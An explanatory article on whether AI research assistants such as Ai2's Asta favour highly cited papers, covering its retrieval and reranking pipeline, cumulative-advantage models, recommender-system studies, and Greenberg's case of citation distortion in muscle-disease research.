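# Popularity bias in search-based AI research assistants and its effect on scientific novelty

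## How a search-based research assistant chooses papers

AI research assistants are programs that answer questions by searching the scientific literature. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the answer using the documents that the search returns and its parametric memory, which is what it can state from training alone. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, and a program that uses it is a retrieval-augmented assistant, or "assistant" for short. A deep research agent is an assistant that runs many searches in sequence, uses earlier results to shape later searches, and writes a report with citations. Elicit, Consensus and OpenAI's Deep Research are well-known products of this general type.

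A research assistant that answers from thirty papers leaves out thousands of others. It may favour well-known papers too heavily and give too little attention to findings that are new, supported by few papers or contrary to the accepted view. Researchers who rely on such tools might then all read the same well-known papers, and science might become less novel, meaning that new work departs less from earlier work. The evidence is mixed. Laboratory tests mostly show language models favouring prominent papers, but one large study of real use found that users read more broadly.

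Asta, a free assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because Ai2 has published so much about how it works. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the report-writing part. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 200,000 queries that people typed into Asta between February and August 2025. One of these, about the relation between "nighttime digital device use and sleep quality", can illustrate how Asta chooses papers.

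### From the question to a candidate set

A search-based assistant can choose only from the papers in its index. Asta searches Semantic Scholar, Ai2's database of scientific papers. Ai2's *Getting Started Guide* (2026) puts the searchable collection at about 12.4 million papers in full text and more than 108 million abstracts. Full-text coverage varies widely by field. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades et al., 2023) gives counts that work out to open full text for roughly one medical paper in eleven and one history paper in eighty-five. For all other papers, the search has at most an abstract, so it will miss a secondary result that appears only in the body of a paywalled article. Very recent papers are less of a problem at this stage, because Ai2 updates the index weekly.

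A language model then rewrites the question into one version for a search by meaning and another for a search by keywords, and turns any conditions the user set, such as a range of years or a particular journal, into filters. Few users ask for famous work outright. In a sample of queries that Haddad and colleagues labelled, under 1% mentioned citations or impact, 5% set a date limit and 11% specified the type or quality of publication. Some of that 11% favoured prestigious work, for example by demanding only "highly reputable" journals. The rewriting could also favour such work. If the model added the name of a well-known sleep researcher to the query, papers with that name on them would rank higher. This is unlikely in Asta, because its rewriting step only paraphrases, but more likely with an agent that composes its own searches.

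The assistant then runs two kinds of search. Keyword search compares words. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage higher for containing the query's words, gives rare words more weight, gives repeated words diminishing credit, and adjusts for the passage's length. Embedding search compares meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and the network is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A passage about teenagers who text in bed and then lie awake can therefore match a question about device use and sleep quality while sharing almost none of its words.

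Asta applies both methods to its full-text collection, which Ai2 has cut into about 285 million passages of a few hundred words at most. Each matching passage gets a combined score:

score = 0.6 × (embedding similarity) + 0.4 × (BM25 score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1)

A passage with an embedding similarity of 0.8 and a rescaled keyword score of 0.5 would score 0.68. The formula does not use citation counts, author names or journals. The highest-scoring passages, up to 256, go on to the next stage.

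The assistant also retrieves up to 20 abstracts from Semantic Scholar's older keyword search, where citations probably affect which papers are chosen. *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* (Feldman, 2020) describes how that search worked at the time. A first stage fetched 1,000 papers and boosted highly cited ones, because the team considered them more relevant. A machine-learning model then reordered the 1,000 papers using 22 features, three of which were citation measures. Matches between the query and the title mattered most, and newer papers scored better than older ones.

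The team trained this model on users' clicks after discarding about a third of the data as noise. They kept a click only if the clicked papers beat all the others on citations, recency or how well the title, authors or venue matched the query. This removed choices where a user passed over both the newest and the most cited paper for a reason that the text matches did not capture. The team made a similar assumption in its final test, where the top results had to follow either citation order or date order to pass.

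Semantic Scholar may have changed its ranking since 2020. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) quotes a later description of the database as emphasising "highly-cited papers with recent publication dates", which suggests that the ranking has stayed similar. But this route supplies at most 20 of the 276 texts that Asta gathers, about 7%.

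### From the candidate set to the report

The assistant chooses what to read and cite from the papers that a search returns, called the candidate set. A second model, the reranker, first reorders them. Embedding search processes the question and each passage separately, which makes it fast enough for millions of texts. Asta's reranker takes the question and a passage together as one input and scores the passage's relevance. This is more accurate but slower, so it is practical only for a short list. Asta keeps the top 50 passages, which removes about four out of five if the search returned the full 276.

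Prominence can affect reranking through wording. Singh and colleagues chose their reranker by testing eight against relevance grades that GPT-4o, a language model, had assigned to passages. They had tuned the earlier search with yes-or-no labels from another model, which agreed with human annotators 80% of the time. If language models tend to grade conventional phrasing as more relevant, that bias would pass into the ranking. The effect would matter most for broad questions, and broad exploration of a topic is one of the most common uses of Asta. Thousands of papers are relevant to screens and sleep, so relevance alone can hardly separate them, and other small biases decide which 50 passages are kept.

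The language model next reads the abstract and selected passages of each remaining paper, one paper at a time. It copies out the sentences that help to answer the question and discards the paper if there are none. Because it handles each paper separately, it cannot compare papers or their citation counts. An assistant that gave its model a list of papers with authors, journals and citation counts would let prestige sway the choice. Fame could still influence Asta's choices, since a model may recognise a classic paper from the abstract alone if the paper appeared many times in its training data.

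The model then plans the report. Singh and colleagues describe the list of section themes as independent of the extracted quotes. The model sorts the quotes into the sections afterward. A plan made this way is likely to follow the usual view of a subject, and a finding that fits none of the themes may have no section to go in.

Asta next adds the abstracts of papers cited in its extracted quotes, even if the search never found them. Singh and colleagues included this step so that reports could cite foundational work. It is also the most obvious way that Asta favours prominent papers, and the effect is strong. Suppose a report uses 30 quotes, and each has the same independent chance *p* of citing a certain paper. The chance that at least one quote cites it is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. This is 96% for a classic that one quote in ten cites, 14% for a paper that one quote in 200 cites, and zero for a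 paper from last month that nobody has cited yet. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found that for half of their test questions Asta cited more papers than it had listed as relevant, and this step is a likely reason. Asta's separate tool for finding papers also follows citations.

Finally, the model writes the report one section at a time, from the question, the quotes for that section and the sections already written. If a section has no quotes, the model writes it from parametric memory and labels the text as its own. This memory favours whatever appeared often in the training data and cannot include results published after training.

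Ai2 has since added a faster report writer, announced in October in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* (Wiggers, 2026). According to the model's documentation, *AstaBrief-8B*, Ai2 trained it on pairs of reports, with two other language models picking the better of each pair. AstaBrief may therefore have learned those models' preferences about what makes a good report. It still writes from excerpts supplied by a search, so the earlier steps still limit what it can cite. A deep research agent repeats the whole cycle, and a preference in the first round can grow because the agent bases its next search terms on the papers it has found.

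### What counts as popularity bias

Popularity bias means giving already prominent items more attention than their relevance and quality warrant. The definition turns on the excess. Take two papers that are equally relevant to a question and equally good, one famous and one obscure. The bias is the difference in their chances:

bias = P(chosen | relevance, quality, famous) − P(chosen | relevance, quality, obscure)

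If the difference is zero, the assistant has no popularity bias, however many famous papers it cites. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023), a survey of programs that suggest papers to researchers, makes a similar distinction for human users. It uses the term "selection bias" when people's ratings are influenced by popularity or citation counts, which may have little to do with relevance or quality.

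A report full of highly cited papers is therefore weak evidence of popularity bias by itself. The user may have asked how a field began, in which case the classics are the right answer. Good and useful papers also tend to attract citations, so an assistant that chose purely on merit would still cite many well-known works. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. Some users want more prestigious sources than they get, and one complained to Ai2 that the articles in a report were "not from top journals". Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found both heavily cited papers and papers with no citations in Asta's reports, but interpreting either group requires some idea of what the questions called for.

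Feldman's team treated citations as a sign of relevance. To the extent that they are, ranking by citations is a reasonable shortcut, and only the part of the boost to highly cited papers that exceeds real differences in quality counts as bias.

The related Matthew effect is the tendency of recognised scientists and papers to gain further recognition over time because they are already recognised. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1968 and named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Search engines can drive this effect. Färber and colleagues report that people click on the first search result far more often than on the second, although they look at both about equally often. Researchers then cite the papers at the top, and the new citations lift those papers in later searches. An assistant could speed up this cycle because it clicks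 on results and makes the first round of citations on the researcher's behalf.

### New, minority and dissenting findings

Popularity bias could harm several kinds of finding, and they do not run the same risks.

A new finding, such as a trial of phone-free bedrooms that appeared online last month, is too recent to have gathered citations or to be in the language model's training data, so citation following cannot reach it and the model cannot recall it. Asta's full-text search puts it at no disadvantage once it is in the index, and Semantic Scholar's ranking may even favour it for its date.

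Suppose 45 studies link evening screen use to poor sleep and five find no link. If their passages are equally relevant, about five of the 50 passages Asta keeps will come from the studies that found no link. A report that left those studies out would give them less than their proportional share. But if the five were large controlled trials and the 45 were small surveys, even a proportional share would be too small, because the five would deserve far more than a tenth of the attention.

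A dissenting finding contradicts the accepted view, no matter how old the finding is or how many supporters it has. For example, a paper might argue that people use their phones at night because they already cannot sleep, rather than that phone use keeps them awake. That paper could be fifteen years old and have hundreds of citations, many from papers that reject it. Search will probably find it, because embeddings reflect a text's subject more than its position. The paper is more likely to be neglected during planning and writing, when the accepted view in the model's memory can shape the outline and reduce the paper to a passing mention.

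One paper can belong to all of these groups, so a test that uses such a paper cannot show which property put it at a disadvantage. An assistant that treats recent papers fairly may still be unfair to dissenting ones, since a new paper may repeat the accepted view.

### What to compare an assistant with

Nobody can directly measure how much attention a paper warrants, so researchers need a stand-in, called a baseline. Their results depend heavily on which baseline they choose.

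Many studies compare the assistant's citations with human reference lists. For instance, they give the assistant the topic of a published article and check whether it cites more prominent papers than the article's authors did. This comparison is realistic because the assistant would replace work those authors do. But their lists are not a neutral standard, because authors also tend to cite famous work. An assistant that matches them may be reproducing the Matthew effect, and one that favors prominent papers more than they do is adding to it.

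Comparing the assistant's picks with random picks from the same candidate set isolates the selection step. Suppose one candidate in five is highly cited. Ten random picks would include two highly cited papers on average, so if the assistant's ten picks include six, it favours something correlated with citations. That could be quality or relevance to the question, since the comparison doesn't control for either. The comparison also misses any bias in the index or the search, because these determine the candidate set.

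Chance variation complicates both comparisons. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found that Asta can cite noticeably different papers when it gets the same question twice, so a gap that appears in one run may not appear in the next.

Altering a paper's metadata is the test that comes closest to the definition of popularity bias. An experimenter shows a language model the same title and abstract with different labels, such as five citations in one version and 5,000 in the other, or a little-known university in place of a famous one. Relevance and quality stay fixed, so a consistent change in the model's choices must come from the label. This test is narrower than others because it measures only the effect of prestige visible to the model, and a model may recognise a famous paper even when its label has been changed. The results also apply less well to a tool like Asta, whose model extracts quotes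 from passages and abstracts that have no citation count beside them.

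## What models and experiments on recommender systems show

A slight preference for prominent papers does little damage in a single answer, but it matters more if it compounds through the Matthew effect. Mathematicians have studied such processes since the 1920s. Economists and computer scientists have studied them in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs and products on sites such as Netflix, Spotify and Amazon. Most of this work predates AI research assistants and little of it concerns scientific papers, but it explains how a preference grows with repetition and what can limit it.

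### How an early lead grows

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) was partly about how scientists choose what to read. He cited a finding that any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. Scientists needed cues about what to read, and one was the author's name, which accounted for 15% to 23% of the articles chosen in a study of psychologists. Merton thought this partly useful, since a good result spreads faster when a famous scientist publishes it. It did harm when reputation replaced judgement. A committee of the British Association once rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh because his name had come off the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it.

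In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price built a probability model of cumulative advantage. Each paper has an urn with one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws a ball at random. If it is red, the paper gains a citation and the ball goes back with another red one. If it is black, the paper gains no more citations. After *n* citations, the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which rises with each citation. Out of 1,000 papers, about 500 end with no citations, 167 with exactly one, and ten with 100 or more. The model produces a few highly cited papers even though all the urns start with the same contents, so a lopsided distribution of citations is not evidence that the most cited papers are better.

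A more general rule lets the strength of the feedback vary. If paper *i* has *c* citations, then

P(next citation goes to paper *i*) = *cᵢᵃ* / (*c₁ᵃ* + *c₂ᵃ* + …)

The exponent *a* sets how strongly existing citations attract new ones. If two equally good papers on screens and sleep have 60 and 40 citations, the leader's chance of getting the pair's next citation at *a* = 2 is 3,600/(3,600 + 1,600), or 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for other exponents, along with the leader's later share of the pair's citations. The middle column assumes that each paper gains citations at its expected rate, with no random variation.

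| Exponent *a* | Leader's chance of the next citation | Leader's share when the pair has 1,000 citations | Leader's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 60% | Settles at a level set by chance, usually between 50% and 70% |
| 1.25 | 0.62 | 67% | Almost certainly close to 100% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 89% | Almost certainly close to 100% |
| Only the top paper is visible | 1.00 | 96% | 100% |

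*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) collects and extends the theorems behind the long-run results. When *a* is below 1, prominence helps a paper, but less than proportionally, so the leader's share falls and the two papers end up with equal shares, whatever their starting counts.

At exactly 1, a paper's chance of getting the next citation equals its current share of citations. Shares stay the same on average, but the effects of early luck are permanent. If two papers start with one citation each, every final split between them is equally likely. If they start with 60 and 40 citations, the trailing paper has only about a 2% chance of finishing ahead.

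When *a* is above 1, one paper eventually receives every new citation. In the example, the probability that this is the current leader is about 99% at *a* = 1.25 and over 99.9% at *a* = 2. At *a* = 2, the trailing paper typically stalls at around 120 citations. At *a* = 1.25, it would gather more than 400,000 before it stopped, far more than almost any real paper receives, so the takeover has no practical importance. The effect that matters at that exponent is the gradual growth in the leader's share, from 60% to 67% over the first 900 new citations.

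The mathematics also covers papers of unequal quality if each paper's chance is multiplied by a number that stands for its merit. At *a* = 0.5, a paper with twice the merit ends up with four times the citations. At *a* = 1, the better paper ends up with nearly all of them, however small its advantage, although this can take a very long time. Above 1, a better paper can lose permanently. If *a* = 2 and citations start out split 60 to 40, the trailing paper needs more than 1.5 times the leader's merit to become the likely winner, or more than nine times if the split is 90 to 10.

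In the extreme case, a tool shows only the top paper, and merit can't help a paper that nobody sees. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove a similar result for a less extreme rule, under which a paper's attraction grows exponentially with its count. If two competing papers both start with large counts, those counts decide which one wins, regardless of merit.

Such a tool can have an effect even if few people use it. Suppose one citation in five comes from people who use it and cite only the leading paper, while everyone else follows the neutral rule of *a* = 1. The trailing paper's share then falls from 40% to about 25% by the time the pair has 1,000 citations, and to 16% by 10,000, and it keeps falling toward zero. Without the tool, its share would stay at 40% on average.

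### Exponents measured in real citations

Citation records can help show how strong this feedback already is in science. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000), Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz modeled a growing literature in which an exponent sets the strength of the feedback. With an exponent above 1, nearly every new paper cites the same old one. They compared the model with data on 783,339 papers that had received 6.7 million citations. The most cited paper had 8,904 citations, equal to about 1% of the number of papers, which is far too few for nearly every paper to have cited it. An exponent of about 0.86 fitted that figure, but so did a version of the model with an exponent of 1, and they cautioned that exponents between about 0.8 and 1 are hard to tell apart.

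Later measurements were higher. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* found that a paper's rate of new citations rose almost linearly with its existing citations, especially up to about 100. *Stochastic dynamical model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process* (2012) estimated the exponent at 1.25 to 1.3. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (Golosovsky, 2018) reviewed these and other measurements and reported an exponent of about 1.25 for large sets of scientific papers.

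Ageing is a large part of why a few classics don't collect nearly all new citations, even with an exponent above 1. In Golosovsky's data, among papers with the same number of citations, the rate of new citations falls roughly with the square of a paper's age, so a paper twice as old gains them at about a quarter of the rate. Researchers look for recent work, which limits how many new citations older, highly cited papers receive. An assistant that ranked papers by total citations regardless of age would weaken this effect.

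Golosovsky also showed that these records fit an explanation in which researchers ignore citation counts and each paper has a fixed "fitness", meaning its power to attract citations. If fitness varies widely enough between papers, citations grow according to the same equation as when researchers favour papers that are already highly cited. A highly cited paper gains more citations because it still has the quality that attracted the first ones. Citation records can therefore look like a rich-get-richer process even if each citation was a judgement on merit. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an experiment, or a model in which the researcher knows the true quality of every item.

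### When popularity helps people find quality

In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) simulated a million successive choices among items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. Some choices were based on quality, so an item of quality 0.8 was twice as likely to be picked as one of 0.4. The rest were based on popularity rank. The team varied the proportion of choices based on popularity and how strongly those choices favoured top-ranked items, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

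When every choice followed quality, the average quality of the chosen items was about 0.67. When every choice followed popularity, it was 0.5, no better than picking at random. The average was highest when about 40% of choices followed popularity and the rest followed quality. In the popularity-based choices, an item's chance of being picked was inversely proportional to its rank, so the first item was twice as likely to be picked as the second. The mixture works better because the popularity ranking combines thousands of weak judgements of quality, and people who follow it benefit from everyone else's effort.

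The benefit disappeared when popularity-based choices were concentrated too heavily on the most popular items. In a list of 100 items, the first item gets 19% of these choices if an item's chance of being chosen is inversely proportional to its rank, and 61% if the chance falls with the square of the rank. In the second case, the simulated market settled early on whichever items had been lucky at the start, and average quality stopped improving. Popularity-based choices that were spread almost evenly added noise and lowered average quality. Popularity always made the final ranking match the quality ranking less closely, but the effect was small when few choices depended on popularity.

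Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which users can recognise the best item only within a random subset of those available. Careless use of popularity stopped good items from rising. When popularity was used moderately and users made a small effort to tell good items from bad, the popularity ranking matched the quality ranking perfectly.

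Both models depend on people who keep judging for themselves. A researcher who reads ten papers and cites the best three adds information to the system, while one who accepts an assistant's three citations unread does not. The assistant judges each passage itself, but if thousands of people use the same language model, their citations repeat one judgement, including its mistakes, and citation counts rise as though many independent readers had agreed.

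People behave much like the simulated users when they can see popularity. In the Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, visitors to a music-sharing site chose songs, and only some of them could see how often each song had been downloaded. According to Nematzadeh and colleagues, total downloads were a reliable guide to quality when visitors saw no counts, but not when they did. "Quality" here means what listeners choose when they don't know what others chose. That standard suits songs better than science, where readers can independently agree on a result that turns out to be wrong.

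### Wider reading for each person, narrower reading overall

Recommender systems may also broaden what people find, and many users say they do. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) showed why individual users can discover a wider range of products while the market as a whole becomes more concentrated. A recommender can lead each person to products they had never seen, but it often leads everyone to the same ones.

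If ten sleep researchers each read three papers in their own specialty, with no overlap, the group reads 30 different papers. If they then start using an assistant that suggests the same four papers to everyone, each might read those four and one from their own specialty. Each researcher now reads two-thirds more, and most of it is new to them, but the group reads only 14 different papers. The four suggested papers make up 80% of all the reading, whereas any four papers made up 13% before.

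Individual diversity is the variety in one person's reading, and aggregate diversity is the variety across everyone's reading. A study that counts how many different papers each user reads measures only individual diversity. Scientific novelty probably depends on both. Someone who reads more widely has more material to combine, but if all the researchers in a field add the same papers to their reading, they may come up with the same combinations.

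Fleder and Hosanagar studied this problem mainly in collaborative filters, the systems behind messages such as "customers who bought this also bought". These systems look for patterns in what people have bought or rated, so they have little data on products with few sales. Fleder and Hosanagar found that whether a recommender narrowed the market depended on basic design choices, and that a seller could choose a design that spread sales more widely.

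A field experiment with a leading North American retailer, covering 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products, supported the prediction (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017, *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*). Collaborative filtering lowered the diversity of sales across a wide range of product categories, compared with having no recommendations. The effect was larger when the system learned from purchases than when it learned from product views. Lee and Hosanagar had reported in an earlier paper that individuals discovered and bought a greater variety of products, but that the system pushed them toward the same popular products.

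Because the retail experiment was randomised, its result is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between people who happen to use recommendations and people who don't. The difference between purchases and views may matter for science too. Like purchases, citations are rarer than views and require more commitment, so a scholarly tool that learned from citations could concentrate attention more than one that learned from what people read. Nobody has shown this with the retail data, and the comparison is only an analogy.

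Recommendations can also change behaviour outside the system that makes them. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports a randomised experiment in which personalised recommendations on Spotify affected what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment did not change. If AI assistants work the same way, they could influence what researchers read even when not using them, and a study that tracked only the papers an assistant displayed would miss this effect.

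### Systems that learn from their own output

The retail experiment compared shoppers with and without recommendations, but it did not isolate what happens when a system trains on choices it has already influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this feedback loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. In the simulation, they could set each user's real preferences and check the recommendations against them.

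Their simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. Each user chose one item per step, weighing its apparent value against its place in the list. The weight fell with rank, so an item in tenth place had to look about six times as valuable as the first item to win. The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders:

- a popularity ranking, which gave everyone the same list
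- content filtering, which matched the attributes of items to each user's interests
- social filtering, which used the choices of a user's contacts
- matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that summarises users and items by a few hidden traits

They also ran a random recommender and an ideal one based on exactly what each user would value. They used the ideal recommender as the baseline because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.

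To measure similarity, the team paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two users who each chose ten items, five of them in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, pairs became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the recommenders at each of 90 steps, the excess similarity kept growing under every system except the random one, and users got no extra value from it.

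Every method also made random pairs of users more alike than was ideal. The popularity ranking had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The smaller effect of content filtering is mildly reassuring about assistants, because their main searches match texts to questions and so resemble content filtering more than the other methods. But matrix factorisation made users about as similar as content filtering did and still concentrated their choices on fewer items, so similarity between users did not determine how unequal attention was between items.

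Some users also lost more than others. Those who got less value than under the ideal system generally also had more excess similarity to their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual preferences lose the most, because a model that summarises everyone by a few traits describes them badly. In science, the equivalent might be a researcher who studies a rare sleep disorder and gets the standard papers on insomnia.

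These results come from a simplified model in which users' tastes never changed and an item's value didn't depend on what else the user had chosen. In reality, a tenth paper that repeats the other nine is worth little. Chaney and colleagues expected a more realistic measure of value to make the losses larger.

Data from working systems fit parts of this picture. Färber and colleagues describe a study by Abdollahpouri and Mansoury (2020) of recommendations based on film ratings and music listening records, in which a user never saw more than 80% of the items. Nobody could look through the whole catalogue anyway, but missing items become a problem when they are the same for everyone. People interested in those items then stand to lose the most.

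Färber and colleagues also report on data from CiteULike, a service that recorded which scientific papers interested its users. In this data, 99% of papers had fewer than 50 interactions. All four recommendation algorithms tested on it recommended more popular papers more often. This may be partly because those papers were more relevant, but the test had no independent measure of relevance. A related problem appeared in a program that learned to recommend citations from existing reference lists. Nearly 95% of its suggestions came from the same field as the citing paper. The figure fell to 82% when the researchers adjusted for authors being less likely to come across work from other fields.

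### Language models as recommenders

Unlike a collaborative filter, a language model can recommend a new film that nobody has watched yet by comparing its description with those of films the user liked. In principle this should reduce popularity bias, and Lichtenberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that a recommender built on a language model was less biased than older systems. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the research similarly and adds that careful prompting can reduce the bias further.

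A more recent survey, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), qualifies this, concluding that off-the-shelf language models often have weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders but can also amplify it. How developers use the models may explain the difference. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) distinguishes between two approaches. Some developers train the model further on records of what users chose, and the model may absorb the popularity patterns in those records. Others leave the model unchanged and describe the user's history in a prompt. This avoids training on the records, but the model still has the associations with popular items that it learned from its original training text.

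*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found signs of popularity bias in a benchmark of language models. It divided items into those that appeared more often than average and those that appeared less often, then compared each group's share of the models' correct and incorrect predictions. The results suggested that the models had trouble recommending the less frequent items accurately, which isn't quite the same as preferring popular ones. A model may make more mistakes about an obscure film because it knows less about it, or because the film's few viewers are hard to predict. The effect on the film's makers is similar to that of a preference for popular films, but the remedy would be different.

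A language model can be less biased than older recommenders and still be biased. Older recommenders are a low standard, because many of them learn almost entirely from what users have already chosen. The measured bias also depends on which kind of popularity a test counts. A film can have few viewers on one streaming service but thousands of articles written about it. A language model that favoured this film would look unbiased in a test that counted only the service's viewers. Similarly, a paper can have modest citations even though textbooks, blogs and news stories have discussed it at length. If a model had trained on all those texts, citation counts alone would understate the paper's prominence in its training data.

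How a system uses its language model also affects how well findings from recommenders apply to research assistants. A film recommender may use the model to name titles from memory or to rank a short list, while Asta mostly gives its models passages that a search has already found. Results about naming films from memory apply best when an assistant falls back on its own parametric memory, and are weaker evidence of how it treats retrieved passages.

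### What carries over to scientific literature

Scholarly search has all the basic conditions for cumulative advantage, and the difference between individual and aggregate diversity applies to any tool that many people share. This difference may be larger for assistants than for online shops, because shops personalise their suggestions, while two researchers who ask an assistant the same question may get much the same papers.

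Readers of science, however, usually want something specific. A shopper may accept one thriller in place of another, but a researcher who needs the effect of evening phone use on teenagers' sleep can't use a more famous paper on caffeine instead. Precise, varied questions therefore limit how much attention a few papers can get, though this protection is weakest for broad questions. Nematzadeh and colleagues cite earlier research on web search engines, which found that popular pages did less to keep new ones from becoming popular when users' queries were diverse.

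The harm from overlooking a paper also depends on whether another paper reports the same result. If two papers do and everyone cites the famous one, the other paper's author loses credit but science loses little knowledge. Merton made a similar point about discoveries that several people make independently, noting that the duplicates improve the odds that at least one version gets noticed. Science loses more when the overlooked paper is the only one with a particular result. Recommender studies rarely measure this difference, because they treat the value of a film or product as a matter of each user's taste.

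Scholarly recommenders also have much less feedback per item. Most films on a large streaming service have many viewers, but there are far more papers than researchers to rate them, and most papers get little or no feedback. This makes pure collaborative filtering impractical for much of the literature, so developers rely more on matching texts, the method that did the least harm in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. Some developers fill the gaps with citation counts or the journal's standing, which makes popularity a factor again.

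Citation feedback is also slower than download feedback. A song's download count can change within minutes, but a new citation appears only after a researcher finds a paper, finishes a study and publishes it, and a search engine indexes the result. If that takes two years, the simulation's 90 rounds of feedback would take 180 years. Research topics would change long before then, and most of today's leading papers would have lost their lead as they aged. Assistants could shorten the cycle if people use them to write papers quickly and other assistants then cite those papers. If a search engine retrains its ranking model on clicks, its earlier rankings can affect later ones within weeks, years before any effect appears in the citation record.

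## Whether highly cited papers are more reliable or more novel

The simulations of recommender systems showed that popularity can lead people to good items as long as it combines many separate judgements of quality. Citation counts might do the same for scientific papers. If the most cited papers were also the most reliable and original, an assistant that favoured them would do little harm. Researchers can check this by comparing a paper's citation count with what later happened to its findings.

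### The case for counting citations

For a researcher with time to read only ten of a field's ten thousand papers, citation counts are an easy way to start narrowing them down. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles get five citations or fewer in their first three years, and only 1.3% get more than 50. It treats citations as a good proxy for scientific interest, which newcomers to a subject often want to gauge.

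Citation counts also correlate somewhat with expert judgments. In a 2014 assessment of British university research, expert panels graded almost 150,000 papers, and analysts compared the grades with 15 metrics. *What is the impact of a research publication?* (Fazel and Wolf, 2017) describes the results for psychiatry, clinical psychology and neurology. Most of the correlations were weak to moderate, and the strongest was with a ranking of journals. The panels knew where each paper had appeared, so the journals' reputations may account for part of that correlation.

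Citations from outside academia may be a better sign of reliability. *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses through evidence maps* reports that, among cancer studies that other laboratories had tried to repeat, those that fully replicated had more citations in patents and policy documents than the rest. The paper used this comparison to illustrate a charting method, not to test the relationship.

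Scientists also cite for reasons unrelated to merit. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that they choose references mainly to persuade readers, and favour statistically significant results that support their own case. A low citation count can mislead too. *Does evaluative scientometrics lose its main focus on scientific quality* summarises a series of studies by MacRoberts and MacRoberts on whether scientists cite the work that influenced them. Scientists credited some publications every time they used them, but rarely or never cited others, or credited them only through secondary sources.

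### How a claim gained authority without new data

Together, these habits can create a false picture of the evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened with one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres too. Greenberg collected every English-language paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research, that addressed the claim up to October 2007. He found 242 papers with 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

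The important comparison was between ten papers with experimental data. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none gave figures on how many muscle fibres were affected. The other six weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory behind the supportive papers. It had found some of the same molecules in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease it examined, so the molecules were not specific to this one.

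The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each, while the six contrary papers received about two each. Reputation can't explain the gap, because the same laboratory had written papers on both sides. The laboratory never again cited one of its own contrary papers, though it made 104 citations to other experimental papers on beta amyloid. Authors left out the contrary data even though nobody published a rebuttal.

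Support for the claim meanwhile grew through papers that had no data on it. Supportive citations rose sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Many of the supportive citations went to review articles, or to experiments on animals and cultured cells that could not show what was in patients' muscles. Greenberg also counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second that cites a third, and found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. Those totals exaggerate the difference, because one new citation to a well-connected paper creates many paths. It is more informative that 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by the same research group.

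Some authors changed the meaning of what they cited. Three later papers cited one of the contrary papers as confirmation, although it had found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Later papers also stated as fact that beta amyloid builds up before other damage appears, citing papers that had only proposed this as a hypothesis. Similar distortions appeared in eight of nine successful grant applications that Greenberg obtained from the US National Institutes of Health.

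He then tested the effect of the omissions by simulating a version of the network in which every paper that supported the claim also acknowledged the contrary findings available at the time. An algorithm of the kind that search engines use to find authoritative web pages classed five of the six neglected papers as "authorities" in this simulation. In the real network, it had given that status to the four supportive papers and to none of the contrary ones. A search tool that ranked papers by citations would have reflected the authors' omissions in its rankings.

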